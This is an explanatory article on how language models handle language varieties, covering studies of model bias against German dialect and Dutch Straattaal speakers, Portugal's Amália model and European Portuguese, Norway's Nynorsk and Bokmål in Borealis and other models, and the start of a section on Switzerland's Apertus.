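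Apparent spelling mistakes do not fully explain why the models judged dialect writers harshly. When the researchers garbled about half of the words in the Standard German texts, the models judged their writers less harshly than dialect writers on every trait except friendliness.

The scores measure how consistently the models follow a stereotype, but not how many marks a dialect speaker would lose if a program assessed a single application. The models had to divide the adjectives and jobs between two people, so even a slight preference would produce a score of 1 if it was consistent. Kondapally and colleagues found that side-by-side comparison increased most differences for African American English, and the same could be true here. Some of the models' guesses are also more reasonable than others. Dialects are more common in the countryside, so *rural* may be a fair inference, but two versions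 of the same encyclopaedia article give no grounds for recommending different careers.

### Do models copy attitudes or exaggerate them?

Bui and colleagues compared models with existing surveys, so they could not say whether the models were more prejudiced than people. Oldenhof and colleagues gave similar tests to models and people, using Straattaal ("street language"), a Dutch variety that developed among young people in multicultural cities. It mixes Dutch with words from Sranan, a language of Suriname, and from Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. For example, *doekoe* ("money") comes from Sranan.

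The researchers measured the implicit attitudes of 83 Dutch speakers with an *Implicit Association Test*, in which participants used two keys to sort words and first names as fast as they could. Participants who were quicker when Straattaal words shared a key with names such as Samira than with names such as Martijn presumably associated Straattaal with migrants. Scores can range from −2 to 2, and the average was 0.99. Participants also rated Straattaal and Standard Dutch on scales from 0 to 100, which measured their explicit attitudes.

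Reaction times would mean little for a language model, so seven models had to assign 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents to one of two names, such as Ayoub or Dennis. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean more stereotyped associations, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 0.80 and Qwen3-30B only 0.05. Forty people who did a shorter version averaged 0.84. By this measure, the highest-scoring models' associations were about as stereotyped as people's, and the other models' were less so.

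People and models can be compared more closely on the rating task because they answered the same questions. The table shows the difference between the ratings for Straattaal and Standard Dutch. Positive numbers match the stereotype.

| Straattaal seems more | People | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5.1 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrant | 45 | 50 | 50 | 34 | −18 |
| Lower-class | 36 | 46 | 45 | 52 | −10 |
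| Young | 42 | 23 | 22 | 23 | −16 |
| Male | 25 | 23 | 9 | 25 | −10 |
| Negative overall | 44 | 6 | 10 | 11 | −10 |

Most models exaggerated the link with social class and understated the link with youth. Their average ratings of Straattaal were also much more favorable than people's, partly because a third of the prompts told the models to answer as a Straattaal user, and in that role they rated it above Standard Dutch. With no assigned role, the reported figures imply that the seven models rated Straattaal about 25 points below Standard Dutch on average, compared with 44 points for people.

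The models exaggerated most clearly when they role-played Straattaal users and non-users. Human users judged the variety about 21 points less negatively than human non-users did, while the difference between the models' two roles was 68 points. The human figure comes from only 62 people, after the researchers excluded those who contradicted themselves about whether they used Straattaal. Even so, the models seem to have turned a moderate difference between overlapping groups into a sharp one.

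Labelling the Straattaal words and the names that suggested a migration background similarly raised the models' scores in the word test, in some cases almost to 1. The labels made no difference to people, perhaps because they had already worked out what the test was about. People gave every Straattaal word to the migrant name in 100 of 160 attempts. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that the word test does not measure automatic attitudes in people, and doubt whether it makes sense to call a model's associations implicit.

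The choice of models also affects how closely models appear to agree with people. The researchers kept only models that could define at least 15 per cent of 228 Straattaal words. GPT-5.1 did best with 36 per cent, followed by GPT-5 mini with 25 per cent. GEITje-7B-ultra, a small model made for Dutch, came third with 20 per cent, ahead of much larger international models. But the researchers dropped it from the main experiments because it hardly distinguished between Dutch and migrant names, and the few associations it had were the opposite of people's. It was the only Dutch model that had passed the vocabulary test, and it remains unknown whether it would have judged Straattaal speakers differently.

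## Portugal: Amália and the choice of European over Brazilian Portuguese

European Portuguese, unlike Bavarian or Straattaal, is a standard language, but it is less common on the web than Brazilian Portuguese because Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal. A model trained on Portuguese text from the web therefore learns mostly Brazilian Portuguese, and may tell someone in Lisbon to take the *ônibus*, although the local word for bus is *autocarro*.

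The two standards also differ in grammar. "They show us" is usually *mostram-nos* in Portugal and *nos mostram* in Brazil, and Brazilians use the gerund where the European standard has an infinitive. According to *A aceitação de variedades não europeias no ensino do português* (Alves and Pereira, 2025), Brazilian television and YouTube have made some conservative Portuguese people fear that the Brazilian norm will displace their own. Portugal's constitution requires the state to defend the use of Portuguese but does not name a variety.

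Prime Minister Luís Montenegro announced a national language model, Amália, in 2024. The name is an acronym and also recalls the fado singer Amália Rodrigues. Arquivo.pt's *Assistente Multimodal Automático de Linguagem com IA* (2025), a set of slides by the project team, argued that foreign models had trouble telling European from Brazilian Portuguese and that relying on American and Chinese AI was a strategic weakness. The first version was supposed to guarantee output in European Portuguese.

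### Choosing the text

Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026) explain in *AMALIA Technical Report* that the team started from EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages that some of its members had helped build, and changed the last phase of its pretraining. But INESC-ID, a research institute that works on the project's speech technology, describes AMALIA as "designed from scratch" in *AMALIA, giving voice to Portuguese identity through Artificial Intelligence*.

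For text from Portugal, the Amália team copied 195 terabytes of archived pages from Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive. They first removed every page from a .br domain to reduce the amount of Brazilian Portuguese. This filter is crude because it keeps a Brazilian blog with a .com address and drops a Portuguese writer's article on a .br site. Some classifiers judge the variety from the text itself, and members of the team later used two of them to score models' answers, but the technical report doesn't describe any such check on the corpus.

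The team then filtered the text using language identification and rules about quality and repetition, with settings adjusted for European Portuguese. After removing duplicates, they used a quality classifier from the EuroLLM project to sort the pages into three groups and discarded the lowest, which left 5.8 billion tokens. Simplício and colleagues do not describe what the filters removed, so readers cannot tell whether informal or regional writing was removed more often than edited prose, as dialect text was in several English corpora.

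The last phase of pretraining used about 107 billion tokens. EuroLLM's original mix supplied 40 billion, and the team added 60 billion to improve the model's handling of long documents and code, plus 1.4 billion of synthetic long texts. The remaining text, from Arquivo.pt, was about 5.4 per cent of the total. Because EuroLLM had already been trained on trillions of tokens, the new Portuguese text makes up well under one per cent of all the model's training data. EuroLLM's own mix may contain more European Portuguese, but the technical report does not break it down by variety.

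### Who wrote the Portuguese answers?

Datasets entirely in Portuguese account for about 17.5 per cent of the 3.2 billion tokens that the team used for supervised fine-tuning. The rest is English, multilingual or translation data. Most of the Portuguese came from other models. The team used Google's Gemma 3 27B to write answers to generated questions and, with their own translation model, to translate English material into European Portuguese. They chose Gemma because they considered it the best open model for European Portuguese.

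A Portuguese linguist curated 200 further items on spelling, sounds, idioms, wordplay and grammar. These total 18,884 tokens, about 0.001 per cent of the mix. The 156 items that teach Amália facts about itself contain more than twice as many tokens.

Amália therefore learned much of its European Portuguese from Gemma, an American model, although the project was meant to reduce dependence on American technology. That Portuguese may still be good, since Gemma writes the European variety well when asked.

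### Preference tuning

The team trained Amália with direct preference optimization, using 200,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data. Amália generated 32 answers to each prompt, and ArmoRM, a general reward model, scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preferred and rejected ones. This improved overall performance but made the model worse at mathematics and at following instructions. The team also noticed that some abilities specific to Portuguese declined, but did not report which ones or by how much.

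They suspect that ArmoRM caused the first two problems by favoring answers that ignored part of the task, but they don't explain the third. A bias towards Brazilian Portuguese seems unlikely to be the main reason, because Amália already wrote mostly European Portuguese. Most of the fine-tuning data was not in Portuguese, so most of the preference pairs probably weren't either. Training on them may have weakened what the model had learned about Portuguese.

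To counter the decline, the team added 180,000 items from their synthetic Portuguese data, more than a third of the final 478,000 pairs. The rejected answers in these pairs came from Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small Chinese model. The larger Qwen 3 8B writes almost entirely in Brazilian Portuguese unless told otherwise. If the smaller model does too, these pairs taught Amália to prefer European Portuguese as well as better answers, whether or not the team intended it.

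### Did it work?

Simplício and colleagues tested word choice with 70 sentences, each with a gap and two possible words. In a sentence about going to the station to buy a ticket, the model must choose between *comboios*, the European word for trains, and the Brazilian *trem*. Amália chose the European word in 50 sentences (71.4 per cent) before preference tuning and 47 (67.1 per cent) afterwards, a difference too small to show that preference tuning did any harm. The original EuroLLM-9B chose it in 41, and Gemma 3 12B in only 15 (21.4 per cent). Guessing would produce about 35, so Gemma is clearly biased towards the Brazilian words.

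Another test, P3B3, uses everyday conversations worded to avoid indicating either variety of Portuguese. A judge model scores the replies from 0 for wholly Brazilian to 100 for wholly European. Preference tuning raised Amália's score from 91.3 to 95.9, while Gemma 3 12B scored 88.3. Gemma did so much better here because the researchers had told the models to answer in European Portuguese. The March figures therefore measure how well a model writes the variety on request and provide little evidence about its default voice.

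Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026) filled this gap in June with *P3B3*. They ran 74 conversations, containing 203 user messages, under three conditions: no instruction, a request for Brazilian Portuguese, and a request for European Portuguese. Gemini 3 Flash scored the answers. On a sample of 200, its scores agreed with those of two linguists at least as well as the linguists agreed with each other.

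| Model | No instruction | Asked for Brazilian | Asked for European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amália | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.4 | 4.9 | 92.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.5 | 9.6 | 88.5 |
| Gervásio 8B | 12.7 | 11.1 | 46.6 |
| Sabiá-4 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 87.2 |

Amália's score of 91.2 is good evidence that the team changed the default voice. No other model in the test came close, and EuroLLM-22B, a larger relative of the model Amália was developed from, answers mostly in Brazilian Portuguese.

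It is less clear which decision made the difference. Gervásio is a Llama model that another team fine-tuned for European Portuguese, and it still answers in Brazilian Portuguese. Ferreira and colleagues infer from this that pretraining data and scale matter a great deal. But Amália and Gervásio also used different base models and example answers, so comparing them doesn't show how much the Arquivo.pt text contributed.

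Amália is also less flexible than its rivals. When asked for Brazilian Portuguese, it scored 34.8, which means it kept many European features. Sabiá-4, a commercial model made for Brazil, was much better at switching to European Portuguese.

An objection to the project is that a one-sentence instruction makes Gemma 3 12B write European Portuguese nearly as consistently as Amália, and Gemma gives better answers. It scored 81.3 per cent on multiple-choice questions from Portugal's national school exams, compared with 68.4 for Amália. Gemma's weights are public, so a ministry could run it on Portuguese servers and keep citizens' data in the country.

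The default still matters because few people think to ask for a particular variety of Portuguese, and Ferreira and colleagues found that weaker models drift back towards Brazilian as a conversation continues. But an office that sets up a chatbot can instruct it once to use European Portuguese with all users, and the newest models tested are much more balanced even without that instruction. The linguistic case for Amália is therefore weaker than when the project began, though these scores don't affect the case for keeping the expertise and training data in Portugal.

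### Which Portuguese speakers are missing?

The tests compare standard European and Brazilian Portuguese, but people in Portugal also speak other varieties. One P3B3 conversation is about what transport to use while the car is being repaired. A teacher interviewed by Alves and Pereira mentioned that the word for a bus is *horário* in Madeira, and that an Angolan pupil had called it a *machimbombo*. Neither word fits naturally on a scale from Brazilian *ônibus* to European *autocarro*.

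Amália's technical report does not mention the Azores or any other region's dialect. *ALBA* (Vieira, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) presents the project's third test, which does cover regional vocabulary. Of its 800 questions about language, 100 deal with varieties of Portuguese. Some of these ask about words from the centre and north of Portugal, Trás-os-Montes, the Alentejo, the Algarve, Madeira and the Azores, and others are about Brazil. A judge model scored Amália at 48.3 out of 100 on this group, compared with 52.8 for Gemma 3 12B and 98.3 for GPT-5.

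Vieira and colleagues report no separate result for the regional questions, but they observe that open models invented regional words. The questions also test what a model knows about regional varieties rather than whether it understands people who speak them. Amaral (2026), in *Muitas vozes, uma língua*, gives the example of Azorean islands where a lamp post is a *pau de fio elétrico* ("electric wire pole"). Somebody from one of those islands would want to know whether Amália understands a complaint about a broken one.

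P3B3 may even count grammar from some regions of Portugal as Brazilian. Linguists who examined the models' answers treated gerunds and pronouns before the verb as signs of drift towards Brazilian Portuguese. But one of the teachers told Alves and Pereira that pronouns before the verb also occur on São Miguel, the largest Azorean island, and gerunds are traditional in parts of southern Portugal. A developer who trained a model to raise its P3B3 score could remove these regional forms along with the Brazilian ones.

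A few thousand people in the north-east speak Mirandese, a separate Romance language that Portugal has officially recognised since 1999. It appears in neither the technical report nor the descriptions of ALBA and P3B3. A filter set to keep Portuguese would have either discarded Mirandese pages or misclassified them as Portuguese.

Brazilians are the largest group of foreign residents in Portugal. They can write to Amália in their own variety, but no published test measures how well it understands them. The P3B3 result suggests that if they ask for replies in Brazilian Portuguese, they will get a mixture of Brazilian and European Portuguese. The team plans to improve the model's reasoning in both varieties.

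Less information is available about the Portuguese of Angola, Mozambique and Cape Verde. In *Trovoada de Ideias*, a teacher's book for courses with African students, Feytor Pinto (2020) distinguishes the older idea that Portuguese has two centres, Portugal and Brazil, from the idea that it has several national varieties. Amália's tests follow the older idea. Ferreira and colleagues leave the African varieties to future work. The address filter removed only Brazilian sites, so African text could have remained in the corpus, but the technical report gives no count.

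Portuguese schools have the same difficulty. In 2024 Alves and Pereira interviewed ten teachers on São Miguel who had taught pupils from other Portuguese-speaking countries. Most favoured accepting those pupils' varieties, but they had no official guidance and followed different rules. One accepted *trem* for "train" but insisted on European grammar. Another corrected *disse a ele* ("said to him") to *disse-lhe*. Several were unsure what to do in national exams, where the official board has said it can credit only the "norma culta europeia", the educated European norm.

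Simplício and colleagues tested Amália on these same exams. A judge model marked answers to 336 open questions from the Portuguese exams using the official criteria, and Amália scored 66.0 against Gemma 3 12B's 76.6. The exams are a sensible test for a model that is supposed to help teachers. But the scores also depend on the school system's choice of norm, so a team that selects the version with the best marks will favor the variety that the board accepts.

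### The launch in July 2026

Montenegro presented Amália in Lisbon on 1 July 2026. Amado (2026) reported in *Governo lança Amália* that the project had received 5.5 million euros in recovery funds and would receive another 1.5 million for a second phase until 2027. The model, its training data and its code are free to use, according to The Next Web's *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model*. Outside researchers can therefore search the data for regional and African text, which they cannot do with GPT-5.

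Paulo Dimas, who heads the Centre for Responsible AI and helped bring the partners together, told Lusa that the model gives the country "sovereignty over the Portuguese spoken in Portugal", as well as over its culture and data (*Sovereign LLM 'Amália' débuts Wednesday*, 2026). He stressed that Amália is "not a ChatGPT" and suits a limited range of tasks, such as summaries for teachers and services for citizens. The project has concentrated on the national standard, although the Portuguese spoken in Portugal also includes that of Azoreans and Brazilian immigrants.

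The model's reception was mixed. Marques (2026) defended it in a newspaper column, *AMALIA*, complaining of a "chorus of criticism" and comparing it with the response to a Portuguese navy drone in 2014. Ledo also warned against judging the model as a Portuguese ChatGPT in *Amália*, a column in the magazine *Sábado*. Such comparisons are unfair to a model of this size and budget, but people who deal with it in a public office may well make them.

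The choice of variety will matter more once public services depend on the model. The Government of Portugal's *LLM AMALIA shows Portugal's potential* (2026) lists customer service, administrative work and decision support among its planned uses. The same page describes Amália as already trained to understand speech and images, although the technical report covers only text. In September the government said these abilities would be added in a new phase, according to RTP's *Modelo de IA Amália vai ter capacidades adicionais para ajudar no atendimento* (2026). Many people who write standard Portuguese speak with a strong regional accent, so a spoken service would need to be tested with speakers from São Miguel, Trás-os-Montes and Luanda, not only on written text.

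## Norway: a national model for two official written standards

Norwegian has two official written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. "I'm not coming home" is *jeg kommer ikke hjem* in Bokmål and *eg kjem ikkje heim* in Nynorsk, and anyone who reads one can read the other. *NorEval* (Mikhailov, Enstad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of Norwegians use Nynorsk, especially in the west. Nynorsk is equal to Bokmål in law, and Bavarian and Azorean Portuguese have no comparable legal backing. Norway is therefore a good place to see whether legal equality protects a smaller variety once a state starts building language models.

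### How Norway got two standards

Norwegians still wrote Danish when their long union with Denmark ended in 1814. In the 1840s Ivar Aasen, a self-taught linguist from a farm in western Norway, travelled the country recording dialects. He built a written standard from what the dialects had in common, and where they differed he usually chose the forms closest to Old Norse. Knud Knudsen, a schoolteacher, wanted to keep written Danish and change it gradually to match the speech of educated townspeople. Aasen's standard developed into Nynorsk ("new Norwegian"), and Knudsen's reforms led to Bokmål ("book language").

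In 1885 the Norwegian Parliament gave equal status to two written standards, now called Bokmål and Nynorsk, whereas France had made one variety the language of the state. Twentieth-century governments then tried to merge the two by bringing the spelling of each closer to the other's. Many Bokmål users resisted, and in the 1950s some parents corrected their children's schoolbooks by hand. Parliament formally dropped the plan in 2002. The reforms left many optional forms. A Bokmål writer can choose *frem* or *fram* for "forward", and a Nynorsk writer can choose *vere* or *vera* for "be".

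About a third of schoolchildren had Nynorsk as their main written language in the 1940s. *Språkstatus 2025* (2025), a review by the state's Language Council (Språkrådet), reports that the share fell from 14.3 per cent in 2004 to 11.4 per cent in 2024. More than half of Nynorsk pupils seem to change to Bokmål before they finish upper secondary school, although this figure excludes those in vocational training. If the decline continues at the same pace, schools will have hardly any Nynorsk pupils in 80 years.

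### The 25 per cent rule

The Language Act, in force since 2022, requires central state bodies to use each standard, over time, for at least 25 per cent of the text they make public. They must offer forms and other self-service in both standards at the same time, and private individuals have a right to a reply in their own standard.

Most state bodies break this law, which sets no penalty. Språkrådet checked 183 of them for 2023 and found that 90 per cent had failed at least one requirement. Of the 168 agencies below the ministries, ten met every requirement, up from one the year before. On average, Nynorsk made up 10 per cent of the text on the agencies' main websites. The ministries had reached 25 per cent, but Norsk Tidend (2026), the members' paper of the Nynorsk organisation Noregs Mållag, reported that their average fell to 22 per cent in 2024 and 14 per cent in 2025. The energy ministry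 reached 50 per cent and the climate ministry 3 per cent. Språkrådet's acting director, Nina Teigland, thought the work depended too much on particular people.

The rule also affects language models, because government websites are a source of training text. A crawler called Målfrid collects text from these websites, and Språkrådet uses it to measure compliance. The National Library offers Målfrid text to developers, and this text contains more Nynorsk than most online sources. Most agencies break the law, but it has still produced Nynorsk text that developers would otherwise lack, and they would have more if the agencies complied.

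### What is copyrighted text worth?

The National Library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 per cent of the newspapers ever published in the country. Much of this text is under copyright. In late 2023, organisations representing publishers and authors demanded compensation if developers trained models on their works, and the culture ministry asked the library to find out how much difference such text makes to the models. The library formed the Mímir project with the University of Oslo and NTNU, the technical university in Trondheim.

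De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) assembled two corpora for *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*. The first had 40 billion words and left out the books and newspapers that publishers control. The second had 82 billion words and included them, along with more foreign text to keep the languages in proportion. The researchers trained a model from scratch on each corpus for the same number of steps, and trained two more starting from the French model Mistral 7B. To separate the effects of different kinds of text, they then took the model trained without copyrighted text and trained it further on nine collections, such as newspapers or fiction.

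The library's Norwegian-language report, Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Mímir-prosjektet* (2024), gives the average change in test scores compared with the model that had no copyrighted text:

| Text added | Change in score |
|---|---|
| All books and newspapers, from the start | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

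Training on fiction made the model's writing more varied but its grammar and punctuation worse. The team called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate, who writes in Nynorsk. Repetition may explain some of this effect. To give each collection the same amount of training, the researchers trained on the fiction more than five times and the newspapers about twice. Copyrighted text made very little difference to the models that started from Mistral, which is how most national models begin.

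The tests included both Bokmål and Nynorsk, but the library's report combines them in one score. Models trained on newspapers alone score nearly as well as those trained on the whole collection, so a government short of money might decide not to pay for books. Åse Wetås, who became National Librarian in 2026 after more than ten years as head of Språkrådet, told Norsk Tidend that books are important because the newspapers contain less Nynorsk and North Sámi, a claim that can't be checked with the combined score.

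### Borealis

In May the National Library of Norway (2026) released Borealis, a family of models in five sizes. The library built them by tuning Google's Gemma 3 for Bokmål, Nynorsk and English. It used text from newspaper publishers in the models, and the government put money in the 2026 budget to compensate the publishers.

At that point the licensed newspapers supplied only about 10,000 fine-tuning tasks, in which the model had to write a headline or an opening paragraph. An open version of Borealis leaves these tasks out. The version that includes them did slightly better on some measures, and the library expected a larger effect once it could use the articles in pretraining. The library used them in pretraining for the models it launched in August, according to *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) by Sigma2, which runs Norway's national supercomputers.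 Two ministers attended the launch and presented the models as language policy as much as technology policy.

For the May models, the library used a method called *prompt baking*. Developers normally control an assistant's manner with a system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation. In prompt baking, they train the model to behave as if it had received the prompt, so people who run it don't need to supply one. This would be a convenient way to set the default voice, for example with an instruction to answer Nynorsk questions in Nynorsk. The library did not say in its announcement whether the prompt mentions the two standards.

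It also does not give the share of Nynorsk at any stage of training or discuss results in the two standards separately. The library could not easily find out how much Nynorsk went into Gemma's pretraining, since Google has not published a breakdown by language. But the library has published the open fine-tuning data, so anyone could count the Nynorsk examples in it.

### How much Nynorsk do developers use?

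At NorwAI, a research centre at NTNU that makes its own models, Nynorsk rose from 1.1 per cent of the Norwegian text in the 2023 pretraining corpus to 5.2 per cent in the 2025 corpus (Gulla, Liu and Zhang 2026, *NorwAI's Large Language Models*). The 2025 share is still less than half of Nynorsk's share among schoolchildren. Only NorwAI's newest model, NorwAI-Magistral-24B, was trained on the 2025 corpus.

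Part of the new text came from the Nynorsk sections of two large web corpora, CulturaX and HPLT. Those sections exist because Nynorsk, unlike South Tyrolean, has its own code in the international catalogues of languages. Official recognition therefore helps during language identification, where unrecognised dialects tend to disappear. But the sorting is incomplete. Språkrådet found that several international web corpora carry both labels, so it is unclear how much of each standard they contain.

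Less is known about the later stages of training. For fine-tuning, Gulla and colleagues had 53 students write nearly 5,000 questions and answers, most of them about Norwegian culture. The students had to know Norwegian expressions and customs, but the researchers do not mention a quota for Nynorsk, and all four printed examples are in Bokmål.

They also used reinforcement learning to improve one of their smaller models at summarising news. The reward depended on how close each summary came in meaning to a reference summary machine-translated from English. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that the test collection containing these references does not cover Nynorsk. The model therefore had no Nynorsk summaries to imitate. Because the reward compared meaning rather than spelling, it is uncertain how a good Nynorsk summary would have scored.

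### How well do models handle each standard?

*NorEval* is a collection of 24 Norwegian tests, 16 in Bokmål and eight in Nynorsk. Mikhailov and colleagues tested 19 open models with it and found that most did better in Bokmål on elementary science, common sense and truthfulness. The pattern did not hold for quizzes from the broadcaster NRK or for completing idioms.

The clearest figures come from the common-sense questions. The base models scored between 41.2 and 61 per cent in Bokmål and between 32.6 and 51.6 per cent in Nynorsk, so the lowest and highest scores were each about nine points lower in Nynorsk. The best Nynorsk result came from NorMistral-11B, which the University of Oslo trained further on Norwegian text. People took some of the tests for comparison, but only in Bokmål, so it is unclear whether the Nynorsk questions were equally hard.

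These tests mostly measure understanding. In spring 2025, Språkrådet assessed writing by having four chatbots produce factual texts and short stories in each standard. Six experienced proofreaders marked the errors in 68,635 words. The table shows errors per 100 words, as reported in Språkrådet's *Språket i KI-genererte tekster* (2025).

| Chatbot | Bokmål, all errors | Nynorsk, all errors | Bokmål, grammar only | Nynorsk, grammar only |
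|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.5 | 1.48 | 2.61 | 0.38 | 1.23 |
| Copilot | 1.28 | 2.35 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| Le Chat | 2.23 | 3.36 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| NorMistral | 1.35 | 2.27 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

All four models made significantly more errors in Nynorsk than in Bokmål. A rate of 2.3 means roughly one error in every other sentence of a typical factual text. Some errors were Bokmål words in Nynorsk sentences, as when NorMistral wrote *dukkene* for "the dolls". Others came from English and affected both standards. For example, Copilot wrote *ho tok eit djupt pust*, a word-for-word translation of "she took a deep breath" that is not idiomatic Norwegian.

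NorMistral made the fewest grammatical errors in Nynorsk, and its developers had fine-tuned it without any data machine-translated from English. But it produced more illogical or unidiomatic passages, so Språkrådet could not rank it above Copilot or ChatGPT. It also made 1.7 times as many errors in Nynorsk as in Bokmål. Training on national text seems to improve a model's Nynorsk without making it as good as its Bokmål, though NorMistral differs from the commercial chatbots in too many ways to be certain of the cause. All four models now have successors, which may write much better.

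The grammar figures probably exaggerate the gap somewhat. The proofreaders counted switching between permitted forms within a text, such as *vere* and *vera*, as an error, and Nynorsk has many of these forms. But they did not count some problems with Nynorsk syntax.

A model could avoid the switching by always using the more common form, but it would then never produce the other accepted forms. Wetås told Norsk Tidend that the models should be able to show both *frem* and *fram* in Bokmål, and both *vere* and *vera* in Nynorsk, because Norway has decided democratically that both standards should allow variation. To do this, a model has to be consistent within each text but vary its forms between texts. Training makes this harder because it favours the more frequent form, as with the Spanish word *imagen* in machine translation.

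### Which standard do chatbots use by default?

None of these tests shows whether a model answers a Nynorsk question in Nynorsk. Språkrådet wanted to measure how well the chatbots wrote, so it asked explicitly for "correct Bokmål" or "correct Nynorsk". *NorEval* compared the two standards mostly through multiple-choice questions.

In a sample of 100 free-form answers from the tuned models that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, 23 were wholly or partly in the wrong language, usually English, Swedish or Danish. The researchers suggest naming the written standard in the prompt, which is reasonable for a test but leaves the work to the user.

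Bokmål is very probably the default when a question doesn't show which standard the user writes, because it makes up nearly all the Norwegian text that models learn from. Many questions, such as *Kan du hjelpe meg?* ("Can you help me?"), are correct in both standards, so a developer has to decide which one the model should assume. The Portuguese team's method would work here too. Researchers could send a chatbot ordinary questions in Nynorsk and others that fit both standards, without any instruction about language, and count the replies in each standard.

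In a 2024 survey by Språkrådet, 28 per cent of Nynorsk users said they switched to Bokmål when using tools like ChatGPT, and 77 per cent did so when searching the web. They may have had bad experiences or expected better results, much as other users rewrite their dialect in the standard. The figure was 37 per cent for chatbots run by public bodies, even though these bodies have a legal duty to promote Nynorsk. It is not entirely clear whether the duty to offer self-service in both standards covers chatbots. According to its annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*, Språkrådet only began in 2025 to work out what counts as self-service.

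### Schools and the Nynorsk movement

The law is stricter about schools. The Education Act requires writing programs used there to support both standards and follow the official spelling. In 2025 Språkrådet twice tested the most widely used programs, from Microsoft, Google and Apple, and none met the requirement in either standard. Språkrådet held meetings with all three companies but saw no appreciable improvement afterwards. In an earlier test, Google's spelling checker for schools missed 74 per cent of the errors in Nynorsk.

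Schools may only use dictionaries that Språkrådet has approved, but there is no such requirement for writing programs, and the ministries have not proposed one. Schools therefore still use programs that do not comply with the law. Språkrådet is worried because pupils take a program's suggestions as authoritative. The problem also affects Bokmål, so even the larger standard is not guaranteed good tools from a foreign company.

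Noregs Mållag wants Nynorsk pupils to have the same conditions as everyone else. Its leader, Peder Lofnes Hauge, argues in Norsk Tidend that children who see less of their own written language in apps and videos get a poorer education. The current Education Act, which Parliament passed in 2023, requires textbooks and similar teaching materials in both standards but exempts other digital resources. In spring 2026 a majority of the education committee agreed to end that distinction, make state grants for teaching material depend on its being available in both standards, and require digital writing tools to support both. Hauge now wants the government to change the law. The movement's youth organisation also wants penalties for state bodies that break the Language Act.

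As head of Språkrådet, Wetås had opposed penalties because it seemed odd for a state to fine itself. She now thinks the question deserves another look, since compliance depends too much on enthusiasts. She said schools had many reasons to be careful with language technology, including privacy and the poor quality of Nynorsk in existing tools. She described the library's models as a base for others to train further, for instance on medical or legal text, rather than as a Norwegian ChatGPT.

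Two months later, Sigma2's chief executive, Hildegunn Vada, opened her speech at the August launch by describing a ninth-grader who would soon be asking a chatbot for help with homework. She said the chatbot should answer in Norwegian but, in the passage Sigma2 published, did not specify which written standard. At the end of 2025, Språkrådet advised that chatbots wrote too badly to guide pupils in their writing.

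The Norwegian news agency NTB has a program that translates Bokmål into Nynorsk in a second, and its editor sees no excuse any longer for not publishing stories in Nynorsk too. Riksmålsforbundet, which campaigns for a traditional form of Bokmål, argues instead that if translation is so easy, Bokmål users no longer need to learn Nynorsk at school in order to work for the state.

Machine translation could help agencies reach 25 per cent, and a Nynorsk user may prefer a translated form to none. But someone who knows Nynorsk well has to correct the translation. Agencies would also publish Nynorsk that follows Bokmål phrasing, and crawlers would collect it as training text for the next models. Agencies could then meet the quota while the models' Nynorsk moved closer to Bokmål.

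### Spoken dialects and Sámi

Norwegians speak dialect in nearly every setting, including Parliament and television, and the country has no official spoken standard. Nynorsk is closer than Bokmål to many western dialects but identical to none of them. An immigrant quoted in Norsk Tidend had learned Norwegian in Bokmål, and her biggest problem when she started work north of Bergen was that everybody spoke the local dialect, *stril*.

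Speech recognition has to turn all these dialects into one of the two standards. In 2024 tests that Språkrådet cites, the best version of the National Library's model NB-Whisper had a word error rate of 11.9 per cent in Bokmål and 21.6 per cent in Nynorsk. The best results were much closer, at 0.09 and 0.11, on a second measure, which compares the meaning of the transcript with that of the correct text and gives 0 for a perfect match. Many of the extra errors in Nynorsk are therefore probably harmless, such as *vera* where the reference text has *vere*. Newer speech collections also cover the dialects fairly well. Dialect speakers can thus expect speech recognition to capture what they say reasonably well, but the transcript will be in Bokmål or Nynorsk rather than their dialect.

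The Sámi languages of the north belong to a different family from Norwegian. In the decades when Parliament was granting Nynorsk equality, Norwegian schools were trying to replace Sámi with Norwegian, much as French schools did with Breton. Sámi now has official status, but the 25 per cent rule does not cover it.

There is very little Sámi text to train on. NorwAI's first corpus had none, and Sámi made up only 0.155 per cent of the Norwegian portion of the 2025 corpus. Gulla and colleagues nevertheless call the Nynorsk and Sámi data "substantial" and recommend the model trained on it for minority languages, but they report no results in Sámi. The National Library of Norway acknowledged in May that the older NorMistral was still very strong on some Sámi tasks. The Borealis family has since gained Sámi models. Wetås expects training on books to improve the models' North Sámi as well as their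 Nynorsk. In June the library had a draft agreement with Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of authors and publishers, and hoped the 2027 budget would include the money for it.

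## Switzerland: Apertus and a charter of national values

Switzerland's national model is Apertus, which ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released in September 2025. The developers chose the name, Latin for "open", because they published the training data and code along with the weights. Unlike the teams behind Amália and Borealis, they trained their model from scratch, in two sizes with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They also wrote a list of values for it, the Swiss AI Charter. Outsiders can therefore check which varieties of the country's languages the developers taught it and which values they tuned it to.

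### Swiss German and Romansh

Switzerland has four national languages: German, French, Italian and Romansh. About five million people speak Swiss German, a group of dialects that vary by region, but write in Standard German. Charles Ferguson used this split as one of his main examples of diglossia. Lawyers and bus drivers both speak dialect, so it lacks the low status that dialects often have in Germany. Many people also write to friends in dialect, though it has no official spelling. Their Standard German has Swiss features too, such as *Velo* instead of *Fahrrad* for a bicycle and *ss* instead of *ß*.

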